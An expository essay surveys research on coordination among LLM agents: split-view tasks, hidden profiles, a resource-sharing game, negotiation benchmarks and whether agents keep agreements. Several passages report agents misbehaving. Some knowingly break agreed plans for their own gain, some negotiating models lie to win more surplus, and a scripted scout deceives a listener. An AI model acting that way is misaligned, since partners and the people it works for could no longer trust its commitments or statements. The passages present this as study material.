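### Why high confidence usually is enough

The economist Ariel Rubinstein turned the generals' problem into a game played by e-mail. In a version with simple numbers, two players gain 1 point each if both act when there is an opportunity. A player who acts alone loses 2, and a player who does nothing gets 0. Only the first player can see whether there is an opportunity, and usually there isn't one. If there is, her computer sends the second player's computer a message, and the two computers automatically reply to each other until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost. Each player sees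 only how many messages his or her own computer has sent.

If the other player acts with probability $q$, the expected payoff from acting is $q - 2(1-q)$, which is positive only when $q$ is above two thirds. Now consider a player whose last message got no reply. Either the message was lost (a 1% chance), or it arrived and the reply was lost (0.99 × 1%, or 0.99%). The chance that the message never arrived is therefore about 50.3%. If the other player wouldn't act without that message, the chance that they act is below one half, so it is better to do nothing.

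The second player won't act without receiving a message, because without one there is probably no opportunity. So the first player shouldn't act after sending one message and hearing nothing back. Then the second player shouldn't act after sending one reply and hearing nothing back. The same reasoning applies to every further message, so the players do nothing even after fifty messages have arrived.

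This is hard to accept as advice. *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman 2017) argues that coordinating in such cases can be rational, and that the models go wrong by assuming too much common knowledge, in particular common knowledge that the players are rational.

Another solution is to remove the replies. The players agree beforehand that the first will send one message and act, and that the second will act on receiving it. The first player is 99% sure that the second will act too, so her expected payoff from acting is 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97. Once he has the message, the second player is sure that she is acting. Neither has a reason to depart from the rule, and they act together on 99% of their opportunities.

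The players never reach common knowledge, because the first player never learns whether her message arrived. They do reach common *p*-belief, a weaker condition that Monderer and Samet (1989) developed in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*. This means that each player believes with probability at least *p* that there is an opportunity, each believes with probability at least *p* that the other believes this, and so on. With one message, *p* is 99%. With automatic replies, it never rises above about 50%, because one player is always unsure whether the last message arrived. Agreeing in advance on what a message means can therefore do more good than another round of confirmations.

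The confidence agents need depends on the stakes. If a mismatched merge did 99 times as much harm as a matched one did good, acting at 99% confidence would only break even, and the checkout agents would do better to test the merged program than to rely on the message. Unlike the generals, they don't have to act at the same moment, so the agent that changes the total function can wait for an answer first. Halpern and Moses describe weaker kinds of common knowledge that suit this situation, such as everyone coming to know a fact eventually, and show that systems can attain them in many practical cases.

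All of this assumes that agents understand the messages they receive, but experiments on pairs of LLM agents show how often they do not.

### The collaboration tax

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang et al., 2026) measured the solo-team gap for 11 models on 32 split-view tasks. Each model did each task 50 times alone and 50 times as a pair of copies. The solo agent gets the whole problem and one chance to revise its answer. In a pair, each agent gets half the information, and the two talk for up to 50 exchanges. The tax for a model on a task is $s_{\text{solo}} - s_{\text{pair}}$, its average solo score minus its average pair score, where scores run from 0 to 1.

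There are three kinds of task. Spatial tasks, mostly mazes and routes, require the agents to agree on a frame of reference, such as where row 1 is. Relational tasks, such as questions about a family tree, require them to match names and categories. Constraint tasks, such as fitting meetings into several people's calendars, require them to agree on numbering and order. Sun and colleagues also had one agent combine both half-views on its own, as Davidson and colleagues had done with their mazes.

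| Family | One agent, whole problem | One agent, both half-views | Two agents, one half-view each | Average share of solo score lost by pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 44% |
| Relational | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24% |
| Constraint | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 15% |

A single agent with both half-views kept 93% to 97% of its score on average, so having a partner accounts for 80% to 86% of the loss, depending on the family. The limit on exchanges explains little of the loss, because only 4% of conversations reached it and excluding them lowers the average loss from 28.1% to 27.4%.

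Working in pairs lowered every model's score most on spatial tasks and least on constraint tasks. The weakest models lost about half of their solo score, and stronger ones lost much less. GPT-5 scored 0.99 alone and 0.93 as a pair, but in CooperBench, GPT-5 pairs kept only 58% of their solo successes. A capable agent can send its half of a puzzle in one message, but it has no comparable way to hand over an hour of work on a program.

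Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did slightly better on constraint tasks as pairs than alone. Sun and colleagues prove that the tax can't be negative if the solo agent makes the best possible use of its information. Real agents don't use their information that well, so a partner can catch their mistakes.

*LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the same on a larger scale with GPT-4.1-mini. Teams of three that divided up jobs under resource limits earned 50% of the maximum reward, compared with 41% for a single agent with all the information. GPT-5.1 did not benefit from collaboration. Its pairs nearly matched a solo agent when planning a menu from tables of numbers (96% against 97%), but fell far behind when some of the information about the guests came as descriptions in ordinary language (56% against 91%). Each agent has to interpret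 such descriptions, whereas agents can pass numbers to each other unchanged.

Sun and colleagues also paired GPT-4.1-nano with three stronger models. Pairs of GPT-4.1-nano copies scored 0.35, and pairs of GPT-5 copies scored 0.93. When the two models were paired with each other, they scored 0.76 if GPT-4.1-nano spoke first and 0.71 if GPT-5 did, both above the midpoint of 0.64. In the survival game ALEM, by contrast, every mixed team coordinated worse than its members' average. A strong agent can finish a puzzle by itself once it has its partner's half, but in ALEM every agent has to act at the right time.

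### Four places where talk fails

To find out where the conversations went wrong, Sun and colleagues had a language model describe 700 failures without suggesting any causes to it. They sorted the descriptions into 16 themes, and the themes into four stages:

1. Ungrounded claims. An agent states something that neither half of the problem contains. Two Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents had to plan a route on a street map, and only one of them could see the walls. It listed several with row and column swapped. The other agent had no walls in its own view to compare them with, and the false walls ended up in the agreed route.
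2. No questions. Two GPT-4o-mini agents, with six clues each to a logic puzzle, took turns announcing clues. Neither asked the other for anything, and their final answer had one of 12 cells right.
3. No combining of views. Two DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents had to cross a maze. One proposed a first step, they agreed on it, and the conversation ended after four messages without a joint map.
4. No recomputation. Another DeepSeek-V4-Pro pair did write out a joint map. One agent then proposed a route and ended the conversation in the same message, although the route crossed a square that its own map marked as a wall.

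A judge model then labelled every conversation on all four stages. On a sample of 100, its labels agreed well with the majority of four human experts on the first three stages and moderately on the fourth. About two thirds of the failed conversations went wrong at more than one stage. Another 13% went wrong at none of them, so the list of stages is incomplete.

In these labels, failure to combine views was the best single predictor of a large tax. In failed conversations, it always occurred with at least one other failure. It usually came with a failure to recompute, because an agent can't check a joint picture that nobody has written down.

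The same stages apply to the checkout. The discount agent should say which file or test run each claim comes from, and ask what the total function returns instead of guessing from its name. Before either agent edits, one should write out what both changes will do to an order in euros. The other should work through an example order itself before approving.

### What four instructions recover

Sun and colleagues tested the stages by adding one prompt instruction for each. Agents had to cite a source for every quantitative claim, ask one specific question in their second message, write out the combined state before proposing an answer, and redo the partner's reasoning before the conversation could end. Together, the instructions recovered 38% of the tax, with a margin of error of 14 points. Conversations took fewer turns but contained 43% more text.

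They then dropped each instruction in turn and kept the other three.

| Instructions in the prompt | Share of the tax recovered |
|---|---|
| All four | 38% |
| Without citing sources | 28% |
| Without the question | 18% |
| Without combining views | 36% |
| Without recomputation | 10% |

Recomputation, in which agents redo a partner's reasoning, seems to matter most. Dropping the instruction to combine views made almost no difference, even though failing to combine them was the best predictor of trouble. Perhaps agents that redo a partner's reasoning have to combine the views anyway. The margins of error are wide, so the order of the middle rows is uncertain.

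The size of the overall gain is also uncertain. Sun and colleagues report an average rise in score of 0.079, but in their comparison of conversation lengths, which covers 31 of the tasks, scores rise from 0.402 to 0.439, about half as much. That starting score is well below the average of roughly 0.62 for pairs of all 11 models, so the instructions were probably tried mainly on weaker models. Strong pairs have less to gain on puzzles of this kind.

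### More turns without better talk

Asking a question helps only if the agent uses the answer. *MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models benefit from back-and-forth conversation. It gave each player 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), divided over two, four, eight or 16 turns. More turns should never hurt, because players can always spread what they would say in two turns over several, and they should help if a speaker can use the reply to decide what to say next.

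Five models played games such as picking out which of six photographs a partner was describing. In most games, allowing more turns either made no difference or lowered scores. Every model did worse on the photograph game when allowed more turns, mainly because the players stopped too early. Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four turns on average when it could use 16. Scores rose with more turns in a game where players look for the one person listed in both their databases, but a script that named people at random beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro.

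People in an earlier study of a similar photograph game chose correctly 86% to 91% of the time, more often than any of the models, and used about 60 words between them. The comparison is rough because they had 12 wrong pictures to rule out, but had no length limit and always had a match to find. Their talk was full of "um" and "okay" and contained less information per word than the models' did, but it usually stayed on the same subject from turn to turn. This fits Clark and Brennan's account, in which people try to minimise their combined effort, so a speaker often offers a rough description and lets the listener ask for whatever is missing.

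When one model proposed a wrong answer in a chess game, the other usually rejected it, so giving in too easily does not explain the models' failures. Agents can judge their partners' claims critically and still fail to get the information they are missing.

### Facts that nobody knows are missing

In a split-view maze, each agent knows it lacks information because it can see that some squares are hidden. Social psychologists have long studied a harder case, the hidden profile, in which the facts everyone holds favour the wrong option, the facts that favour the right one are scattered among the members, and nobody is told that the others have different information. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of human studies, which found that such groups spent much more time on shared facts than on unique ones and chose correctly less often than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

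Anthropic gave such problems to groups of four Claude agents, which had to vote for one of two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. Across 400 runs per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so in 17% to 36% of runs, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Random choice would have been right half the time, so for most models the shared evidence made the decision worse. The scores look more like one model that can do the task and several that can't than like performance rising with model intelligence, which is how Anthropic describes them.

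*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such problems. In one, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. All of them know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, which makes it look like the worst choice. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact alone rules out the bridge. The other two agents hold a similar pair of facts about the tunnel to East Town.

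Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. On three of the problems, 12.5% of people were right before discussion and 38.5% after it, which closed about half of the gap to the 60.4% accuracy of people who had all the facts from the start. Discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 0.8% to 23.3%, closing about a third of the gap to the 73.3% it reached with all the facts.

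Li and colleagues then made every agent disclose everything it knew in the first round. On 18 of the problems, GPT-4.1 groups went from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could evidently use the facts once they had them, so the main failure was that nobody brought them up in time. Disclosing everything isn't practical when each agent has read thousands of files, but a lighter procedure achieved most of the improvement. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason the favourite might be wrong, before the group decided. GPT-4.1 groups reached 80.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash groups 72.7%.

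These gains are probably somewhat inflated. Gemini 2.5 Flash groups scored 55% on the full benchmark, so 17.3% is a surprisingly low starting point for a set of 18 problems, 15 of them chosen at random. The procedure would still be an improvement over a 55% baseline.

### One liar among four scouts

An agent that learns to heed information from only one source becomes easier to deceive. In another of Anthropic's tests, a listener made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't see. Four scripted scouts sent it partly overlapping reports, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. The listener wasn't warned that a scout might be unreliable, but it could find out because a false report would eventually contradict an honest one. As the rate of lying rose, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% correct, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

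A simple calculation shows why a general increase in trust or doubt can't fix both problems. Suppose the facts that everyone has put the chance that candidate A is the better hire at 25%. One colleague then reports a fact that only it has seen, and which would raise the chance to 75% if true. A listener that believes the report with probability *t*, and learns nothing from an invented one, should put the chance at

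$$0.75\,t + 0.25\,(1-t)$$

With *t* at 90%, this comes to 70%, and the listener picks A whether the colleague is honest or lying. With *t* at 30%, it comes to 40%, and the listener rejects the colleague in both cases. Any fixed level of trust gets one of the two cases wrong. Trust would have to depend on the source, as it does among people, who can rely on reputations, courts and reviewers. Anthropic points out that agents don't yet have equivalents.

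The two tests do differ in a way an agent could use. The lying scout contradicts what other scouts report about the same thing. In a hidden profile, the lone fact contradicts only the conclusion the others have drawn. An agent should become suspicious when two sources disagree about the same observation, but ask for more detail when one source merely disagrees with the majority's choice. This rule would miss a liar that lies only about things nobody else can see. That is less of a problem on the checkout job, where an agent that hears something surprising about the discount rules can often ask for the file and read it.

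## Agreeing on a joint plan

Two agents writing checkout code can share every fact and still have to agree on a method. For example, a customer with a £50 order and a £5 discount, paying in euros at €1.20 to the pound, owes €54. The program can take £5 off and convert the remaining £45, or convert both amounts and subtract €6 from €60. Either method works if both agents use it. But if the discount agent's code converts the £5 to €6 and subtracts 6 from the £50 total, and the currency agent's code then converts the resulting 44 as pounds, the customer pays €52.80.

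### One plan, or two that happen to fit

Two individual plans are compatible if both can succeed together. The checkout agents have compatible plans if each happens to choose pounds first. In a joint plan, each agent also chooses its part with the other's in mind, and both know how the parts fit together.

Separate plans and a joint plan look the same until something changes. Suppose the currency agent learns that the payment company wants every line of the order in euros, so it moves the conversion to the start. If it has only its own plan, it has no reason to mention the change, but if it has a joint plan, it has also changed the discount agent's part, and the two agents need to talk.

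Bratman requires agents' sub-plans to mesh, but they need not be identical, as *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) points out. How much the agents should agree on depends on the task. *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning* ranks theories by how much mutual belief they require, from agents dividing the task and planning their pieces separately to agents agreeing on every step and the reasons for it. Less agreement is enough when a partly correct plan still has value, as when a house ends up painted in two colours. Agents building a checkout need more agreement, because a checkout that gives two different totals is useless.

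Researchers who built dialogue systems saw joint planning as a cycle. In *A Plan-Based Model for Response Generation in Collaborative Task-Oriented Dialogues*, one party proposes a plan, the other evaluates it, and they modify it until both accept it. They have to resolve conflicting beliefs as soon as these come up, or each may go on building a different plan.

*When Plans Collide*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, draws on Bratman to divide the process into three stages:

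1. Mutual responsiveness: the agents get the information about each other that they need for planning.
2. Joint plan formation: they negotiate and commit to one shared plan, not two parallel ones.
3. Sub-plan execution: each agent's actions fit the joint plan right up to the moment of decision.

According to the paper, LLM agents fail at every stage. They disclose too little, accept proposals made without the relevant information, and abandon plans they agreed to.

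### Ten stones

A small example shows what the agents have to agree on. Two agents share 10 stones. Each has one project that needs 6 stones and earns 60 points, and another that needs 4 and earns 30. Neither can claim more than 6 stones. They claim stones simultaneously, and if their claims total more than 10, both get nothing.

| Claims | Points for each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | 60 and 30 | 90 |
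| 5 and 5 | 30 and 30 | 60 |
| 6 and 6 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The equal split wastes a stone on each side, because 5 stones pay no more than 4.

If the agents can't talk, each has to guess what the other will claim. Claiming 4 always earns 30 points. Claiming 6 earns 60 if the other claims 4 and nothing if the other also claims 6, so the two choices earn the same on average when the other claims 6 half the time. If each claims 6 at random half the time, they overdraw the supply in a quarter of rounds and earn 60 points between them on average, no more than if both always claimed 4.

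If the agents can exchange messages first, the messages are cheap talk, meaning that they don't change the payoffs or bind anyone, but they can still help. If one agent says it will claim 6 and the other believes it, the other does best by claiming 4, and the first then does best by claiming 6. Neither gains by breaking the agreement, so it needs no enforcement. They still have to settle which agent gets the 6, and over several rounds they can take turns.

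### The resource game

In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) built a larger version of this problem. In each of a game's four rounds, two agents share a supply of 10 units of one resource, 10 of a second and 6 of a third, with names such as wood, stone and gold. Each agent has a budget, can buy at most two kinds of resource, and has three private projects that turn particular mixtures into points. The agents send up to five messages each and then buy separately. If their purchases of any resource exceed the supply, both get zero for the round. Afterwards, each sees what the other bought but not how many points the other earned.

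This is almost certainly the game in *When Plans Collide*. Both abstracts describe an iterated, multi-turn game in which two agents allocate shared resources to private projects and the best joint outcome is verifiable. Both report that single agents find solutions that pairs miss, and the failures they list overlap. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* has a separate ICML entry, but the two papers look like one experiment interpreted using two theories, Bratman's theory of planning and Clark and Brennan's theory of grounding, so it would be a mistake to count them as independent confirmations. All the figures below come from Yao and colleagues.

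They measured how far the agents' interests conflict with a compatibility ratio. Let $M$ be the most the pair can earn together, and let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the most each could earn if it had the supply to itself. The ratio is

$$\frac{M}{V_1+V_2}$$

When the ratio is 1.0, both agents can have their best outcome at once. In the stone example, the ratio is 90 / (60 + 60) = 0.75. Yao and colleagues tested ratios of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. They also varied whether an agent kept the same partner or met one whose memory had been wiped, and whether the projects stayed the same from round to round, which made 12 conditions. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash) formed six pairings, and each pairing played 10 games per condition, for a total of 720 games and 2,880 rounds.

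To find the source of the pairs' losses, they compared these games with three baselines:

- **One agent with all the information.** Yao and colleagues kept only scenarios that every model could solve alone at the first attempt. A pair that fails therefore does so on a problem that each member could have solved.
- **No talk.** The agents buy without exchanging messages.
- **Full disclosure.** Each agent's prompt lists both agents' projects before they start talking.

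### What talking adds

Talking made a large difference, most of all when the agents' interests conflicted. Efficiency is the pair's earnings as a share of the highest possible total. In both columns, each model was paired with a copy of itself.

| Compatibility ratio | Efficiency without talk | Efficiency with talk | Overdrawn rounds without talk | Overdrawn rounds with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
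| 0.5 | 18.0% | 63.2% | 78.2% | 30.5% |
| 0.8 | 29.0% | 75.3% | 67.0% | 18.8% |
| 1.0 | 56.8% | 87.2% | 38.5% | 8.8% |

Even when their projects were fully compatible, pairs of agents that did not communicate overdrew the supply in more than a third of rounds. Each agent may have several equally good purchases, and not every combination fits within the supply.

Messages help here, as they did in the survival game ALEM but not in CooperBench, because a few agreed quantities fit into a sentence.

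Copies of one model are at a disadvantage here because similar agents tend to choose the same thing. At a ratio of 0.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini overdrew in 10.6% of rounds when paired with each other, but in 30.0% and 22.7%, respectively, with their own copies. Their efficiency was also higher together (79.8%, against 63.7% and 68.2%). In ALEM, however, mixed teams did worse.

### What full disclosure leaves unsolved

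Full disclosure would fix the problem if pairs fell short only because they lacked information. Yao and colleagues tested full disclosure in 120 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The table gives shares of rounds, except for efficiency and the last row.

| Measure | Projects private | Projects disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Overdrawn | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Efficiency | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Best joint outcome reached | 52.9% | 50.0% |
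| Unresolved misunderstanding | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Broken agreement | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| Mediocre deals that the pair repeated unchanged | 23.1% | 46.7% |

Disclosure nearly eliminated misunderstandings and left broken agreements almost where they were. Pairs also reached the best joint outcome no more often than before.

The drop in misunderstandings may be partly due to how the game named its projects. Both agents had projects called project_a, project_b and project_c, with different requirements. In one game, an agent said that project_c needed two stones, and its partner replied that it needed five gold. Each was right about its own project, but they argued as if one of them had the wrong rules. Agents overlooked the prompt's statement that the other party had different projects. Seeing both lists side by side would clear up that confusion, so disclosure may achieve less when the two agents'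 projects have different names.

The 14% figure for broken agreements also needs care. A language model assigned the labels, and on 40 rounds that people also labelled, it agreed with them moderately well on misunderstandings and somewhat better on broken agreements. It was told to count any specific public statement that the partner could rely on as an agreement, whether or not the partner had accepted it. In the example that Yao and colleagues print, an agent says it is "leaning toward" fiber and then buys other resources, which is more a misleading announcement than a broken agreement. Some of the 14% are therefore these milder cases, though disclosure evidently did little about either kind.

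Full information had a different effect in the task-allocation study by Wang and colleagues, where it more than closed the gap between teams and a single agent. GPT-5.1 teams earned 80% of the maximum reward when each member had part of the information and 96% when every member had all of it, compared with 92% for a single agent with all the information. The corresponding figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 were 53%, 88% and 80%. The agents in that study shared one reward, and a leader submitted one final plan for all of them, so no member could agree to the plan and then do something else. The tasks differ in other ways too, but this result is what one would expect if much of the remaining trouble in the resource game arises when separate agents each carry out part of a plan.

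### When a shortfall is not a failure

The prompt told each agent to maximise its own reward over the whole game, but the optimum rate measures the pair's reward. When the agents' interests conflict, the choice that maximises one agent's reward may not maximise the pair's.

In one scenario, the first agent can turn 1 stone and 5 wood into 9 points, and the second can turn 5 stones and 1 wood into 9. Each also has less valuable projects. The best joint total is 19 points, with the first and second agents earning either 1 and 18 or 12 and 7. If each runs its 9-point project once, they earn 18 in total. The scoring counts this as a missed optimum, even though the second agent has no obvious reason to accept 7 points to raise the total by one, and the first has even less reason to accept 1.

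Low optimum rates at a ratio of 0.5 are therefore weak evidence of bad planning. Scenarios with a ratio of 1.0 are a better test, since neither agent has to give anything up. With every project disclosed, Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini still missed the best outcome in about 36% of those rounds. The pair's efficiency was around 90%, so the misses were mostly small.

### How pairs settle for less

Some pairs settle on a plan too early. In 12.9% of rounds, an agent told its partner what to take, typically in its first message, before either had learned anything about the other's projects. Such an offer can reduce what the pair earns. In the stone example, suppose the second agent's 6-stone project pays 100 instead of 60. If the first agent opens with "I'll take 6, you take 4" and the second agrees, they earn 90. If they had compared projects first, they could have earned 130.

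Yao and colleagues conclude that following such offers leads to poor outcomes more often than not, but their figures support this only for games in which the projects changed every round. In those games, agents followed 20.9% of proposals exactly and got a poor outcome, and followed 14.4% exactly and got the best one. In the first round of games with fixed projects, 12.2% led to the best outcome and 8.2% to a poor one. Those percentages match 6 and 4 proposals out of 49, so the sample is probably tiny. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 44% of proposals, while GPT-5 mini accepted 21%.

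Agents can also stop negotiating too early by settling on an equal split. In one game, an agent proposed taking 6 stones and leaving 4. Its partner asked for the reverse, saying that 6 stones would let it run a project twice for 18 points. The first agent suggested 5 each, and the partner agreed. They never compared how much the sixth stone was worth to each of them, which could have settled who should get it. Pairs split a resource equally in 12.5% of rounds, and about half of those rounds fell short of the best outcome. Disclosure cut these poor equal splits from 5.0% to 1.7% of rounds, presumably because agents could see the waste.

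A pair of agents may keep a deal that works even when a better one exists. Agents almost never repeated a pair of purchases that had overdrawn the supply (0.6% of the time). But in games with fixed projects, they repeated 29.2% of the deals that had paid something but less than the maximum. An overdraw pays zero, so agents can see that it failed, but a mediocre payoff doesn't show them that they could do better. Pairs repeated mediocre deals less often when one agent's memory was wiped each round (15.9%, compared with 40.7%), so remembering a deal can be a disadvantage.

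In the stone example, two agents that keep splitting equally earn 30 each per round. Taking turns at 6 and 4 would earn them an average of 45 each per round. In the real game, the agent with the higher reward changed between consecutive rounds only 16.3% of the time, and pairs alternated through all four rounds in 2.2% of games.

With full disclosure, agents repeated mediocre deals twice as often. Yao and colleagues suggest that agents with all the facts settle on a plan early and don't reconsider it. Some of those deals may also have been deliberate compromises, such as 9–9, which an agent pursuing its own reward would be right to repeat.

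Telling agents to reason about their partner's goals didn't clearly help. In 20 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the optimum rate fell from a baseline of 20.7% to 16.3% with this instruction, while an instruction to share project details raised it to 28.8%. With so few games, either change could be due to chance.

### Forgetting the plan

The scenario with the 9-point projects also produced the clearest case of a plan that failed after both agents had accepted it. One agent proposed taking 2 stones and 8 wood, leaving 8 stones and 2 wood for its partner, GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini accepted and bought exactly that. The proposer then received a message that its partner had finished and that it had to submit a purchase. In its private reasoning, it returned to its own list of projects and worked out that 10 wood would let it run its best project twice, so it bought 10 wood. The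 two agents had now claimed 12 wood when only 10 were available, and both got nothing.

Yao and colleagues call this "proposer amnesia" and say the agent's reasoning makes no reference to the earlier proposal. But the agent did refer to the conversation when it assumed that its partner had taken 5 to 8 stones "as discussed". It lost only the part of the agreement about wood.

This doesn't look like a calculated betrayal, because the extra wood would have helped only if GPT-5 mini had bought none, and GPT-5 mini needed wood for its project. In other games, agents did seem to break an agreement knowingly after noticing a better option for themselves. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully separated forgetting an agreement from deliberately breaking it. Repeating the agreed quantities in the final prompt might help a forgetful agent, but an agent tempted to break the agreement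 would need a reason to keep it.

Agents also stray from plans that involve no other agent. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) reports that agents that declared a plan and then acted freely kept to its structure in only 22–45% of runs across three benchmarks. Software that enforced the structure raised success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and from 36% to 44% on a set of real programming problems. These gains suggest that many departures were mistakes. An agent that loses track of its own plan will probably lose track of a shared one too.

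Sticking to a plan can also be a mistake. According to *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), agents often continue with an obsolete plan after a teammate has visibly changed strategy. The paper proposes an agent that keeps a running estimate of how its teammate works and replans when the teammate's behaviour contradicts that estimate. A checkout agent, for example, should keep returning an amount plus a currency while the agreement holds, and stop once its partner's code shows that it no longer does.

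### Bargaining against a rival

Many studies of negotiating agents measure how much an agent wins, which is a different skill. A supply-chain experiment makes the difference easy to see. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had a seller and a buyer agree on a quantity $q$ and a total payment $T$. Each unit costs the seller 30, and the buyer resells it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand $D$ is likely to be high or low. Their expected profits are

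$$\pi_{\text{buyer}} = 60\,\mathbb{E}[\min(D,q)] - T \qquad \pi_{\text{seller}} = T - 30q$$

When the two are added together, $T$ cancels out. The quantity alone determines how much the pair earns, and the payment only divides it.

Liang and Xu tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations. Models that bargained with copies of themselves reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the available profit. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideally rational bargainers. The extra rounds matter a good deal if delay carries a penalty, but a round takes these agents only seconds, and Liang and Xu treat that penalty as a stress test.

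More capable models created more value, with the strongest group capturing 98.9% of the available profit and the weakest 91.0%. The weakest group also accepted deals that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, which the strongest never did. How the two sides split the profit depended more on which company made the model than on how capable it was. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen's strongest model was good at creating value, but as a seller to other companies' models it kept only 27% of the profit.

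*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) makes the same separation with cases from an MBA negotiation course. It measures both the size of the "pie", meaning the joint gain over walking away, and how the parties divide it. In a job negotiation with several issues, 23 pairs of students achieved 0.874 of the largest possible pie on average. Pairs of GPT-5 agents achieved 0.960, and pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents 0.800.

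Zhu and colleagues then added what they call a shared-intentionality scaffold. Before each message, it has the agent track the other side's perspective and likely preferences, and plan its own goals and tactics for the round.

| Model | Pie without the scaffold | Pie with the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| Grok-3 | 0.854 | 0.962 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 0.895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
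| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 |

The scaffold helped weaker negotiators a lot and GPT-5 hardly at all. Despite its name, it gives the agents nothing shared, because each fills in its own notes and tactics privately. The gains show that structured thinking about the other side helps agents find better trades, but not that the agents formed a joint plan. In negotiations with several issues, the scaffold also reduced how often Claude Sonnet 4.5's sums were right, from 80.0% to 56.8%.

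Winning a large share of the surplus does not necessarily make an agent a good partner. When GPT-5 negotiated a property price with students who had taken the course, it won 60.3% of the surplus, though the students always played the seller, which may have affected the split. In a negotiation with seven issues, students who had received extra coaching won 53.8%, a lead that could be due to chance. Among the models, those that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share, while those with a better reputation than their opponents tended to get a smaller one. Judging agents by the surplus they win would therefore reward some lies.

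Knowing what the other side wants isn't enough to find good trades either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents negotiated a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty. When only the seller received a ranked list of the buyer's priorities, it identified them accurately and then mostly gave way on them. On a scale from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (ideal), the buyer's result rose from 0.650 to 0.719 and the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. The first price named predicted the final price much better than how much either side cared about price did, which resembles the deference to first offers in the resource game.

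Cosentino and colleagues then made both agents state, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return. When both sides were informed, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals they reached were no more efficient. In an example from the study, each agent made its own plan and proposed a sensible exchange, but the two exchanges interfered with each other.

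### Why good bargainers can make bad partners

Ranking agents on the stone game by how many points each one wins rewards always claiming 6, which helps an agent only when its partner doesn't do the same. An agent that always claims 6 ranks above a partner that yields, because it gets 60 points and the partner gets 30. But two agents that always claim 6 both get nothing, while two that yield earn 60 in total.

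Bargaining studies also tend to end at agreement, before the difficult part of a joint plan, which is carrying it out. Once the parties in PieArena or the supply-chain game agree on terms, software calculates the payoffs from the contract. The agents don't have to remember the agreed quantity an hour later, or buy it separately without seeing what the other side is doing. An agent with proposer amnesia could therefore do very well in these studies.

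Bargaining skill still matters. Finding the quantity that earns the most, or noticing that one side cares about the start date and the other about salary, is part of forming a good plan, and stronger models are better at it. The checkout agents benefit from comparing methods and working out which one suits both features. The discount agent gains nothing merely by talking its partner into converting at the end, because both agents still have to write code that does so.

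## Keeping agreements and making them checkable

Suppose the checkout agents agree to take the discount off in pounds and then convert the rest to euros, and each writes its part where the other can't see it. Several things could make them stick to the agreement:

- **Memory.** The agreement is still in the agent's context, or in notes that it reads, when it writes the code.
- **Disposition.** The agent gives weight to having promised, even if another method now looks quicker.
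- **Reputation.** Partners will hear of a breach and trust the agent less next time.
- **Penalties.** A breach costs something to the agent or the person it works for.
- **Enforcement.** Software refuses any action that would break the agreement.

An agent that has forgotten its promise can't weigh its reputation or a penalty against breaking it. Only enforcement works without memory.

### Who is bound after a reset

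After an LLM agent makes a promise, software may wipe the agent's context, copy it into a second agent, or replace it with a summary before the promise is due. A person remains the same person over that time.

| | Context wiped | Context copied | Context summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Gone, unless a note survives elsewhere | Every copy remembers | Only what the summary kept |
| Disposition | Still in the model, but with no promise to act on | Every copy has it | Acts on the summary's version |
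| Reputation | Stays with the agent's name, if it keeps one | Copies share it, or start afresh under new names | Unchanged |
| Penalties | Fall on whoever pays, often the user | Fall on whoever pays for the copies | Unchanged |
| Enforcement | Unchanged | Works if the software counts all copies together | Unchanged |

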